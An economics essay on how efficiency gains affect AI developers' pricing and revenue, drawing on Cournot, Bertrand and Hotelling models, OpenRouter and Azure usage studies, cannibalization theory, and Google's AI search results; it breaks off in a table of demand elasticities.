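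A period here is the time rivals need to notice a price cut and respond. AI developers publish most of their prices and can change them within days, and no firm values money a few days away at a quarter less than money today. By this measure alone, the leading developers could easily sustain high prices. But Ivaldi and colleagues also find that tacit collusion is unlikely in an industry driven by innovation, because a firm that may soon lose its position to a better product has less future profit to protect. If there were a one-in-ten chance each period that a newcomer would displace all four firms, their threshold would rise from 75 cents to 83 cents. Easy entry also makes collusion harder, as do differences in cost, because a firm with much lower costs has little to fear from a price war. Secret discounts make cheating harder to detect. The theory identifies where collusion could last but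 can't predict whether firms will collude.

Firms find it harder to keep holding back from the new method than to keep holding back output. Suppose the four Cournot firms have all adopted the method and are holding output at its old level, each making $26.5 a period. A firm that expands makes $28.7 for one period, then $12.5 a period once the others expand too. It gains so little and loses so much that restraint is more profitable even if the firm values next period's dollar at only 13 cents today. Now suppose none of the firms has adopted the method, and each makes $17.7 a period. A firm that adopts makes $33.7 a period until the others catch up, and $12.5 after that. If they catch up after one period, restraint is more profitable only if the firm values next period's dollar at 76 cents or more. If they take three periods, the figure is 91 cents.

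Firms would also struggle to check on each other, because while prices are easy to see, a developer can rewrite the software that runs its chips without telling anyone. Ivaldi and colleagues consider collusion over research and development "very unlikely" because firms can't easily monitor it and its results are uncertain and slow to arrive.

Competing sellers have sometimes agreed to hold back improvements. The European Union fined carmakers that had agreed not to clean their exhaust gases better than the law required, a case that Loupia's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (2026) compares with recent proposals in AI. The Phoebus cartel, a group of light-bulb makers formed in the 1920s, aimed for bulbs that burned out after about 1,000 hours so that customers would have to keep buying them, according to Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014). A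 longer-lasting bulb resembles a model that needs fewer tokens, since the customer buys fewer units for the same result. According to Fortnightly's *Light Bulb Cartel*, bulbs had previously lasted at least 2,500 hours, and the cartel broke up in the early 1930s as General Electric's patents expired, outside competitors grew and the members quarrelled.

The Phoebus case is weaker evidence than it looks. A British government commission reported in 1951 that ordinary bulbs were designed to last at least 1,000 hours even before the cartel existed. A longer-lasting bulb also gives less light at the same wattage, according to Wikipedia's *Phoebus cartel*, so a shorter life was partly a way to get more light from the same electricity.

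In September 2026, AI developers openly discussed jointly limiting the pace at which they develop more capable models, but not prices or serving costs. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an exemption from competition law so that rival developers could discuss joint limits, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Amodei's stated reason was safety. Less than two weeks later, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

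The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US courts could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining an antitrust exemption with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect existing developers from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argued that developers don't need an exemption because the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which quotes both men, points to official guidance from 2014 that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks but not their prices, output or costs. That guidance would not allow an agreement to keep tokens expensive.

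## Rivals whose products differ

The Cournot and Bertrand models assume that buyers see no difference between sellers' products. Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, objected that a shop that raises its price slightly doesn't lose all its customers at once. Some stay because they live nearby, others because they like how the owner does business or go to the same church. Each seller therefore has some monopoly power over its own customers.

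AI customers can be attached to a model in the same way. A company may have written its instructions to suit one model, or found that the model handles its kind of work better than others.

### Two firms on a line

Hotelling pictured buyers spread evenly along a street with two shops. In the version used here, the shops stand at opposite ends. Every buyer buys exactly one unit from whichever shop is cheaper after adding the cost of travel, and t is the cost of travelling the whole street. For AI models, distance represents how poorly a model suits a buyer, and t represents how strongly buyers prefer the model that suits them better. A buyer at one end switches to the far product only if it is cheaper by at least t, while a buyer in the middle switches for any difference in price.

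If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1's share of the buyers is:

share = 1/2 + (p₂ − p₁)/(2t)

A firm with unit cost c₁ then makes the most profit by charging (p₂ + c₁ + t)/2.

Suppose there are a million buyers, t is $3 and a unit costs $6 to produce. Both firms charge $9, because the best reply to a price of $9 is (9 + 6 + 3)/2, which is also $9. Now firm 1 finds a way to produce a unit for $3. If firm 2 kept its price at $9, firm 1 would charge $7.50. But firm 2 lowers its price to keep its customers, although its costs haven't changed. Firm 1 then cuts its price further, and the prices settle at $7 for firm 1 and $8 for firm 2.

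| Situation | Price | Share of buyers | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts (each firm) | $9 | 50% | $4.50 million | $1.50 million |
| One adopts: the adopter | $7 | 67% | $4.67 million | $2.67 million |
| One adopts: the holdout | $8 | 33% | $2.67 million | $0.67 million |
| Both adopt (each firm) | $6 | 50% | $3.00 million | $1.50 million |

Adopting is a dominant strategy, as it was for the four Cournot firms. Once both firms have adopted, each earns a third less revenue but the same profit as before. Buyers receive the whole saving of $3 a unit.

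If the new method is free, the firms end up no worse off. If it costs each of them $500,000, both still adopt it, and each earns $1 million instead of $1.5 million. If it costs $1 million, only one firm would adopt it. That firm's profit would rise from $1.5 million to $1.67 million, but its rival's profit would fall from $670,000 to $500,000 if the rival adopted it too.

### How far behind a firm can fall

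Matsumura and Matsushima (2008), in *Cost differentials and mixed strategy equilibria in a Hotelling model*, give the prices when costs differ. With the firms at opposite ends of the line, they are:

p₁ = t + (2c₁ + c₂)/3

p₂ = t + (c₁ + 2c₂)/3

Subtracting one from the other shows that the difference in price is only a third of the difference in cost. The cheaper producer keeps part of its advantage as profit, and the other firm accepts a thinner margin. The holdout's most loyal buyer, at its own end of the line, leaves when the price difference reaches t. So the holdout keeps some sales as long as:

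c₂ − c₁ < 3t

In the example, the limit is $9, which is more than a unit costs to produce. Even if the rival produced at no cost, the holdout would keep a sixth of the buyers. If t were $1, the limit would be $3, and the holdout would lose all its customers after the rival's improvement. With identical products, t is zero, and any cost advantage is enough to take every customer.

Keeping some customers may not be enough to stay in business. If each firm also had a fixed cost of $1 million, the holdout would lose $330,000. The largest cost gap it could bear without a loss would be about $1.65 instead of $9. AI developers have very large fixed costs, so a developer could run out of money while it still had loyal customers.

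A lower-cost rival can also try to make its product the same as the other firm's. Matsumura and Matsushima let the firms choose their positions on the line before they set prices. When costs are similar, the firms stay as far apart as they can, because this softens price competition. Once the cost gap exceeds about 0.8t, the lower-cost firm would rather copy the other's product. In the example, it could then charge just under $6, sell to everyone and make almost $3 million instead of $2.67 million. The other firm would want to move away again, so no pair of positions suits both.

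### The reward for cutting costs

Suppose a new method saves d dollars a unit, and t measures how attached buyers are to their preferred product. With a million buyers, the first firm to adopt the method gains d/3 + d²/(18t) million dollars in profit. A firm that catches up gains d/3 − d²/(18t) million, provided it still had customers before adopting. For a small saving the second term hardly matters, so cutting costs adds about the same profit however attached buyers are. For a saving of $3, their attachment makes a visible difference.

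| Strength of attachment (t) | Gain from adopting first | Gain from catching up | Holdout's share of buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.50 million | $0.50 million | none |
| $3 | $1.17 million | $0.83 million | 33% |
| $12 | $1.04 million | $0.96 million | 46% |

Stronger customer attachment makes it less profitable to be the first to adopt an efficiency gain. But it makes catching up more profitable, because the follower, unlike a firm in Bertrand's model, has customers of its own and earns more from each of them. Differentiation also protects the follower while it is behind.

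Firms also decide how much to spend on looking for improvements. In *Innovation and Competitive Pressure*, Vives (2008) found that, across many kinds of market, two common meanings of "more competition" have opposite effects. Adding firms to a market tends to reduce what each spends on cutting costs. Making their products closer substitutes increases it, provided that average demand for each product doesn't shrink. Larger markets also increase spending per firm. Part of the reason is that saving a cent per unit is worth more to a firm that sells more units, and each firm sells fewer in a crowded market.

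*Competitive Pressure and Innovation at the Firm Level* (Beneito, Coscollá-Girona and colleagues, 2015) tested the theory on data from Spanish manufacturers for 1990 to 2006. Where products were closer substitutes, firms did more to improve their production methods and less to develop new products. If AI models become more alike, developers may put more of their effort into serving them cheaply. Many new developers entering the market would counteract this by leaving each with a smaller share.

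### When adopting lowers a firm's own revenue

In the farm and Cournot examples, a seller that adopted always took in more money than it would have by holding out. This is also true in the Hotelling example when t is $3, but not when buyers are strongly attached.

Let t be $12, with everything else as before. If neither firm adopts, each charges $18 and has revenue of $9 million and a profit of $6 million. A firm that adopts alone lowers its price to $16. Its revenue drops to $8.67 million, but its profit rises to $7.04 million. If its rival has already adopted, adopting too lowers the firm's revenue from $7.79 million to $7.50 million and raises its profit from $5.04 million to $6 million. Adopting therefore reduces a firm's revenue and increases its profit whether or not its rival adopts.

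When one firm adopts, its revenue falls because its rival cuts its price from $18 to $17 to protect sales. If the rival had stayed at $18, the adopter would have charged $16.50 and its revenue would have risen to $9.28 million. In this model, a small cost cut by one firm reduces its own revenue when t is larger than the unit cost.

AI developers may well be in this position. In the Hotelling model, firms with equal costs charge t more than marginal cost, so Anthropic's serving costs of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue would imply that t is 85% of the price. If both firms halved their serving costs, prices and revenue would fall by 7.5%. This calculation is crude, because some of Anthropic's income comes from subscriptions and its marginal cost may be far above its average cost while chips are scarce. But it suggests that when serving costs are a small part of the price, even a large gain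 in efficiency need not reduce revenue by much.

### When lower prices bring in new buyers

Hotelling assumed a fixed number of purchases, which he described as "the extreme of inelasticity". Because of this assumption, the firms in the example keep none of a saving they share.

Suppose instead that each product also attracts newcomers who would use that product or none, and t is $3 again. Each firm gains a sixth of a million newcomers for every dollar its price is below $12. At a unit cost of $6, both firms still charge $9. Each sells a million units, half of them to newcomers, and earns $9 million in revenue and $3 million in profit. If both firms' unit costs fall to $3, they cut their prices to $7 and each sells 1.33 million units. Each firm's revenue rises slightly to $9.33 million, and its profit rises to $5.33 million.

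With half as many newcomers, revenue would fall from $6.75 million to $6.33 million and profit would rise from $2.25 million to $3.52 million. The firms pass on only part of the saving because newcomers don't compare the two products, which weakens price competition. In either case, the firms could recover at least part of what they paid for the new method.

### What buyers pay for the model they prefer

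*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses two sources of data to study how loyal business customers are. The first is OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models through one interface. OpenRouter publishes each model's prices and use, and the paper covers use from January to December 2025. The second is Microsoft's cloud service Azure, which supplied records of individual companies' use from July 2023 to June 2025.

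Neither source represents the whole market. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and programming recently accounted for almost half of its tokens. Azure has more established customers, but the only widely used models it offered in those years were OpenAI's.

The researchers compared the input prices of 152 models on OpenRouter with their scores on an index that combines eight benchmarks. At equal scores, open-weight models cost 85% to 91% less than closed ones, depending on which other features the comparison held constant. In a later version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that used only OpenRouter data, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026) also estimated the gap at about 90%.

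Yet open-weight models had only about a quarter of the tokens in December 2025. The 2025 paper's introduction puts their share consistently below 30%, but its weekly data show it rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August before falling back. The researchers attribute the decline to popular closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, which was cheap and which one coding app offered free. So the shift back to closed models doesn't show that buyers had stopped caring about price.

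A customer who pays $10 for a closed model when an open one with the same benchmark score costs $1 must value the differences between them at $9 or more, or not know about the open one. The benchmark may not measure qualities that matter in practice. Customers may also have doubts about privacy, support or a little-known brand.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) also used OpenRouter data and found that closed models received 80% of the tokens and more than 95% of the revenue. Open models usually matched the best closed ones on benchmarks within three to six months. Many users stayed with a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored higher. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving those users to the better open models would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, or about 70% of what they spent. Most of that sum is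 revenue that developers of closed models would lose if those users switched.

How long customers stay attached to closed models depends on why they are attached, and Nagle and Yue could not separate switching costs from brand loyalty, trust or reluctance to use foreign models. Nagle told MIT Sloan that some companies have valid concerns about the cost of switching, while others hold misconceptions about open models. Customers may drop their misconceptions quickly, but they have reason to keep paying for a closed model if it does a job better than its benchmark score suggests.

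### Prices, uses and habits

Closed developers rarely changed a model's price after release. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks and open ones in 10.5%. Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its customers got a better model instead of a lower bill. A developer whose models have no close substitutes can hold its prices steady, whereas companies that host open-weight models have to keep adjusting their prices to match one another's.

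Different models led in different kinds of work, so several developers can each have a strong position somewhere. In late 2025, Google's models were the most used in just over half of the 12 categories that OpenRouter tracks, while programmers had preferred Anthropic's until Grok Code Fast 1 arrived. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, was between 3,000 and 5,000 in many categories and close to 8,000 in translation, well above its level for OpenRouter as a whole. Prices also differed by category. Customers working on search-engine optimization paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, compared with 17 cents for translation.

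These positions were short-lived. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 had existed in February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of tokens at some point in the year. In Hotelling's terms, developers have to choose a new position on the line every few months. Many of a rival's customers will soon be choosing a new model anyway, so an efficient newcomer doesn't need to wait for them to lose their attachment to the old one.

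In the Azure records, slightly more than half of companies used only one model in a given month in mid-2025, down from over three-quarters two years earlier. Most companies with several models still gave more than 90% of their work to one of them. Demirer and colleagues think these companies were mainly experimenting. But a company that ran an OpenAI model on Azure and an Anthropic model on another cloud service would count as using only one. In an earlier analysis, Fradkin (2025) found that apps commonly used several models at once. A customer that already runs a second model, even for only 5% of its tokens, can move work to it more easily than a customer that would first have to set one up.

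### Competition within each group

Open and closed models may compete less with each other than with models in their own group. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University, estimated how use shifted with price between August 2025 and February 2026. When one product became 10% more expensive, use of another product in the same group rose by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product in the other group rose by less than 0.1%.

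The estimate has weaknesses. Individual models' prices barely moved, so Lisk combined each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products and used the average price customers paid for each. That average changes when customers move to a cheaper model in the same product, even if no developer changes its prices. Lisk also assumed that the market divides into open and closed models. The result shows that this division matters, but a division by task or price might matter more.

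Lisk's estimate of how buyers respond to a product's own price is harder to believe. A 1% price rise reduced a product's use by only 0.78%, which would mean that developers could raise their revenue and lower their costs by charging more. Developers may be keeping prices low to attract users. The estimate may also be too low, since it rises to 1.10% under a different assumption about how much AI use takes place outside OpenRouter.

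If the division between the groups is real, a price war among open models would at first do little damage to OpenAI or Anthropic. A price cut by one of these closed developers would threaten the other more.

### Many hosts for one model

Demirer and colleagues report that the number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and that at least ten of them offered each of the 14 most widely hosted open models. A closed model usually had the same price wherever a customer bought it, because its developer controls who can sell it.

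Hosts of the same open model charged very different prices, even though they should come close to the identical sellers in Bertrand's theory. The standard deviation of hosts' prices reached 1.7 times the average price for some models. Faster hosts charged more, and about one in seven hosts generated text more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model. Hosts also differ in how they treat customers' data and in which country they operate. Not all customers switched when a cheaper host appeared, and the study estimates their price elasticity at only slightly above one.

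These differences give a host some protection, but probably less than a closed developer has. A host that invents a faster way to run a model competes with dozens of companies that sell the same model and are working on the same problem. A customer who prefers that model can buy it from another host.

### Buyers who moved to cheaper models in 2026

The rise of open models on Vercel between April and August 2026 was a much larger shift than any on OpenRouter in 2025. In July, the news site The State of AI reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek led Vercel's ranking by tokens and that Z.ai, also Chinese, had climbed to fourth.

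The article also suggests that Anthropic still received most of the spending there because companies use an expensive model to test whether an idea works, then move the job to a cheap open model once they understand it well. If so, a customer can be strongly attached to Claude for new work but hardly attached to any model for routine work. Vercel's totals can't confirm this because they don't show whether companies moved existing jobs to Chinese models or used those models for new jobs.

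If attachment weakens, closed developers will lose more profit than they would from a shared efficiency gain. In the original Hotelling example, halving t from $3 to $1.50 while the unit cost stays at $6 lowers the price from $9 to $7.50. Each firm's revenue falls by a sixth, to $3.75 million, and its profit falls by half, to $750,000. When both firms halved their costs instead, revenue fell by a third but neither lost any profit.

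## Replacing one's own profitable product

In the examples so far, efficiency gains let a firm make the same product for less. Sometimes the gain is a new product, such as a small, cheap model that can do most of what the firm's best model does. Some customers then buy the new product instead of the old one, which economists call cannibalization.

Suppose a developer charges $10 per job for its best model and spends $4 to serve each job. It could also sell a smaller model that costs $1 per job to serve, but customers would pay only $5 per job for it. Whether the smaller model raises or lowers the developer's profit depends on how many of its jobs would otherwise have gone to the best model.

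| Jobs taken from the best model, out of 100 on the smaller one | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | +$100 | +$160 |
| 60 | −$100 | +$40 |
| 80 | −$300 | −$80 |

Revenue falls if more than half of the smaller model's jobs moved from the best model, because the smaller model sells for half the price. Profit falls only if more than two-thirds did, because the smaller model earns $4 a job after serving costs and the best model earns $6. If both models sold at the same price, cannibalization couldn't reduce revenue, even if every customer switched.

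### What the old product already earns

*Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why a monopolist may do little to improve on a product that already makes money. The argument is about inventions that cut costs. For the monopolist in the earlier example, whose buyers want 10 − p units at a price of p dollars, an invention that cuts its unit cost from $6 to $2 raises its profit from $4 to $16, so the invention is worth $12.

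Now suppose many competing firms serve the same buyers at $6, and an outside inventor licenses the method to them. The inventor can charge a royalty of $4 a unit, because the firms' total cost is then still $6 a unit. They sell four units, so the inventor collects $16. The invention is worth $4 more to the inventor than to the monopolist. This difference equals the profit the monopolist was already making. The economist Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect.

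An invention that cut the unit cost only to $5 would be worth $2.25 to the monopolist and $4 to the inventor. The monopolist sells fewer units to keep its price up, so the saving applies to fewer units. Arrow showed that as inventions get smaller, the gap shrinks in dollars but grows relative to the invention's value.

The monopolist still gains in both cases, so the replacement effect weakens its incentive to pay for research but doesn't give it a reason to reject a free improvement.

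Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, warns that Arrow's ranking does not apply directly to new products. A monopolist, unlike a newcomer with a single product, can sell the old and new products side by side and charge more to customers who value the better one. OpenAI similarly sells its cheap Luna model beside the more capable Sol.

*Product Innovation Incentives* compares how much a monopolist gains from adding a new product to its old one with how much a newcomer gains from selling the new product in competition with a firm that sells the old one. In the paper's version of Hotelling's model, the monopolist gains more than the newcomer only if the new product is better than the old one. An established developer may therefore be keen to launch a stronger model but slow to launch a cheaper, weaker one.

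### When a rival could launch first

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped this assumption in 1982 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If a rival will launch the new product anyway, the firm already in the market can't keep its old profits by waiting.

Suppose a developer makes a profit of $100 million a year from its current model. A new model would raise this to $110 million but cost $30 million to develop, leaving $80 million in the first year. If a rival launched the new model instead, the developer's profit would fall to $40 million.

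| The developer's profit in the first year | It launches the new model | It keeps only the old one |
|---|---|---|
| No rival can launch | $80 million | $100 million |
| A rival will launch if the developer doesn't | $80 million | $40 million |

The developer keeps its old model if it has no rival, but launches the new one if a rival threatens it, even though it then makes $20 million less than it did before the threat.

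The threat of a rival also raises the amount the developer would spend. A year of the new model is worth only $10 million to the developer without a rival but $70 million with one, the difference between $110 million and $40 million. If the rival would make $45 million from the new model, it can't afford to outspend the developer. The developer has more at stake because the two firms would compete and make only $85 million between them, less than one firm would make alone.

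This reasoning holds only if launching first keeps the rival out. Gilbert and Newbery assumed a perfect patent and no other way into the market. AI developers rarely have such protection, since a competitor can train a similar model of its own. If the rival launched too and the developer's profit fell to $60 million, the developer would have only $30 million left after paying for development, less than the $40 million it would make that year by waiting. A threat of entry therefore gives a firm reason to replace its own product only if the new product saves enough of the firm's profit to cover its development cost.

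Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that their result also depends on patents not being sold. If the winner can sell the patent, a newcomer that is better at research will always win the patent race.

Having several incumbents weakens the argument further. Gilbert describes a 1985 result by John Vickers that, under Cournot competition, a newcomer will bid more than any established firm for an invention that reduces costs slightly. An established firm that outbid the newcomer to keep it out would protect its competitors' profits as well as its own, but would pay the full price itself.

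### When success is uncertain

Gilbert and Newbery treated research like an auction, in which the firm that spends the most is certain to win. In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum published a model in which spending only improves a firm's chances of winning, and the replacement effect again reduces the incumbent's incentive to spend.

In another version of the example, the new model makes the old one worthless, and whichever firm develops it first makes $110 million a year. The challenger makes nothing now, so coming first this year is worth $110 million to it. Coming first is also worth $110 million to the incumbent if the challenger would otherwise have succeeded this year. But if neither firm would have succeeded, it is worth only $10 million, because the incumbent would still have made $100 million from the old model. If these two cases are equally likely, coming first is worth an average of $60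 million to the incumbent.

The incumbent therefore invests less than the challenger. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) concluded that the incumbent will win the patent less than half the time.

Her result holds most reliably when the new product completely replaces the old one. According to Gilbert, an incumbent can still outspend a challenger under uncertainty if the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, and in some plausible examples it invests at more than twice the challenger's rate. A developer that expected its current model to keep selling alongside a rival's new one would therefore have more reason to hurry than one that expected to lose all of that model's sales.

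### How long hard disk makers waited

The theory leaves open which of these motives is stronger in practice. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measures them among makers of hard disk drives, where established firms were slower than newcomers to adopt a new generation of product. It uses data on the industry's firms from 1981 to 1998, which Igami compiled from trade publications (Igami, 2011 draft).

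Igami fitted a model in which each firm decides whether to innovate based on its future profits and its competitors' likely moves. The model includes three forces: the incentive to protect sales of the old product, the incentive to innovate before rivals do, and differences in the cost of innovating. Researchers can use such a model to estimate how firms would have behaved without one of these forces.

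Cannibalization accounted for at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and newcomers. It held incumbents back even though they had strong reasons to move before their rivals and could innovate at substantially lower cost than newcomers. The figure doesn't mean that incumbents would have innovated 57% sooner without an old product to protect, and it depends on the model describing these firms' decisions correctly. But it is direct evidence that established firms can remain reluctant to replace their own products even when they face competition.

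### New Claude models and old ones

Anthropic has repeatedly replaced its own best-selling models. Demirer and colleagues used their OpenRouter data to track use of leading models for about 20 days before and after six launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Claude 4 Sonnet's early use likewise came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although many customers stayed with the older model.

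This is nearly complete cannibalization, but it probably didn't reduce Anthropic's revenue. Prices were almost unchanged, so a customer who switched paid about as much as before unless the new model used a different number of tokens. The study has no figures for Anthropic's revenue that would confirm this.

A new model that sells to the same customers at the same price brings in little extra money at first, and the developer still has to pay for training it. Arrow's monopolist would have had little reason to develop one. Anthropic may have expected its customers to leave for a better model if it didn't supply one, or it may have expected the new model to attract more work later. Three weeks of usage data aren't enough to tell which.

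Fradkin (2025) suggests in *Demand for LLMs* that rivals may have lost so little to Claude 3.7 Sonnet because customers willing to pay for the best coding model were already using the previous Sonnet and could easily switch to the new one. Brand loyalty could also explain it.

Other launches displaced less use of existing models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model that was not among the most capable, seems to have added to total use. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 seems to have done the same, gaining a large share within a week while Claude 4 Sonnet kept growing at its earlier pace. Cheap models can evidently be used for new work as well as for work previously done with expensive ones. On Microsoft's Azure, however, the share of companies using the two most popular older models dropped steeply as soon as GPT-4o arrived in May 2024. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones there, so GPT-4o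 was mostly competing with OpenAI's own older models.

These comparisons can mislead in both directions. Fradkin points out that a large app might have joined OpenRouter in the same week as a launch. Total use was also rising quickly, so an older model could lose customers to a new one without its use falling.

### OpenAI's open-weight models

In August 2025 OpenAI released free open-weight models alongside the ones it sells. When a customer switches from a paid OpenAI model to a free one hosted by another company, OpenAI loses all the revenue from that use. These switches lower OpenAI's total revenue unless the free models bring in enough other business to offset the loss.

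The loss may still have been small. Customers who wanted an open model could already choose one from DeepSeek or another developer, the equivalent of the rival in Gilbert and Newbery's argument, so OpenAI could not have kept those customers by holding back its own.

After the release, open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter fell over the rest of the year, so there is no sign there of a rush from closed models to open ones. But this share covers every developer's open models and leaves out customers who bought directly from OpenAI or ran the free models on their own machines, so it can't show whether the release reduced OpenAI's revenue.

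### AI answers in Google search

Google had far more to lose, because it earns its search revenue mainly from advertisements, and a person who gets an answer directly may have no reason to click on one. In 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries that appear above the ordinary results on many searches. It also offers AI Mode, a separate, conversational form of search.

The best evidence on AI Overviews comes from an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google on desktop computers and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A second group saw Google's normal pages. The researchers sent a third group to AI Mode, but so many people in it dropped out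 or bypassed the extension that its results are only exploratory.

AI Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summaries clicked on 0.38 unpaid links per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 for people whose summaries the extension had hidden. In a revised version presented in July, Agarwal (2026) put the reduction at 39.8%. The summaries had no measurable effect on clicks on advertisements or on how often people searched.

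So AI Overviews reduced visits to other websites but did not affect Google's paid clicks. The links inside the summaries do little to make up for the lost visits. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which used a month of browsing records from 900 people in the United States, found that users clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to an AI Overview. The experiment is strong evidence about what individual users do, but it could not show whether advertisers would eventually pay less for each click.

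Consistent with the experiment, a Google executive said in 2025 that the same searches earned money at the same rate with or without AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*.

Ads in Google's AI Mode earn less than ads in traditional search. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors in October 2026 that growth in AI Mode searches had held back revenue growth because of their "lower monetization", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says Ads In AI Mode Earning Less Than Traditional Search Ads*. He didn't say how much less they earned, and TechCentral.ie's *Google looks for ways to recoup billions invested in AI* reports that Google publishes no separate figures for AI Mode advertising.

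Search revenue kept growing year over year in 2026, but the growth rate fell from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Third-quarter search revenue was $63.35 billion, up from $56.57 billion a year earlier but almost unchanged from $63.27 billion in the second quarter. Net income at Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 24% in the third quarter, although operating income rose 30%. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes the drop in net income largely to losses on Alphabet's investments.

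Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that paid clicks rose by 8% and the average price of a click by 4%, which together account for the 12% rise in revenue. But growth in paid clicks had slowed from 13% in the previous quarter, while the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

Schindler said exchange rates were the largest cause of the slowdown since the second quarter. He also cited changes in spending by retailers and media companies, so AI Mode explains only part of the slowdown.

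Whether AI Mode lowers Google's revenue depends on how many of its searches replace ordinary ones and how much each earns. Google says that most are searches people would not otherwise have made. If 40 out of 100 AI Mode searches replaced ordinary ones, and each earned half as much as an ordinary search, Google would gain the revenue from 50 ordinary searches and lose the revenue from 40. If each earned only a third as much, Google would gain the revenue from about 33 and still lose the revenue from 40. Extra searches can't reduce revenue, so if AI Mode has lowered Google's revenue, some of its searches must have replaced ordinary ones. But Schindler may only have been explaining why revenue grew more slowly than the number of searches.

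Conversational search may earn less partly because people use it before they are ready to buy. According to a study of almost 1,900 websites, cited by TechCentral.ie, online shops in the US data took in about $0.89 per visit from ChatGPT advertisements and $2.45 per visit from Google search advertisements. Shops can't pay as much for visitors who spend less. Google is now putting advertisements into more AI Mode conversations, which could narrow the difference.

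Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, compared the change to the shift to mobile phones, when Google also improved the product first and worked on earning money from it afterwards. Gilbert and Newbery would expect an incumbent to act this way if its users could get AI answers elsewhere. Google's behavior doesn't prove that this threat was the reason, because the company also expected AI to make people search more. Knowing whether AI answers have reduced Google's revenue would require knowing how many people would have left for ChatGPT or another assistant if Google had offered only links.

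## Whether cheaper AI brings in more revenue or less

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked it in early 2025, when DeepSeek's cheaply trained models led many people to predict that AI companies would need fewer chips.

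### A claim about elasticity

A Jevons effect requires total computing to rise, not just sales, since people buy more of almost anything when it gets cheaper. If a new method halves the computing that each token needs, total computing rises only when customers buy more than twice as many tokens. Demirer and colleagues show that if competition keeps the price equal to marginal cost, total computing rises only when the price elasticity of demand is above one, which is also the condition for sellers' revenue to rise.

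Revenue and computing use can move in opposite directions when a developer keeps part of the saving. If it halves the computing per token but cuts its price by 25%, and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, it sells 54% more tokens. Its revenue rises by 15% while its computing use falls by 23%. Figures on chips or electricity therefore can't be used as a substitute for figures on revenue.

### One host, one model and the whole market

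Researchers can measure the elasticity that one seller faces much more easily than the smaller one for the whole market.

Suppose ten companies host the same model and each sells 100 million tokens a day. If one of them cuts its price by 10%, its sales rise to 111 million and its revenue barely changes, but 8 million of the extra tokens come from the other nine hosts. If all ten cut their prices by 10%, each gains 11 million tokens from its own cut and loses 8 million to the others' cuts, so its sales rise only to 103 million and its revenue falls by 7%. The elasticity is about 1.1 for one host and 0.3 for all ten together. It is lower still for AI as a whole, because some of the 3 million extra tokens each host sells would come from other models.

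Customers' response to a lower price can also be much larger over a year or two than over a few days, because a company may need months to decide what to automate, write the software and test it.

### What daily prices show

Demirer and colleagues estimated how a host's sales respond to its own price, using 32,539 observations from OpenRouter in 2025. Each observation is the number of tokens that one company sold of one open-weight model on one day. They related this number to the host's input price, its speed, the delay before it starts to answer, and the amount of text it accepts at once, then repeated the calculation with stricter controls. The elasticities they report (−0.55, −1.08 and −1.11) are negative because sales fall when the price rises. The ranges below are calculated from their standard errors.

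| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The date and the host's measured qualities | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.73 |
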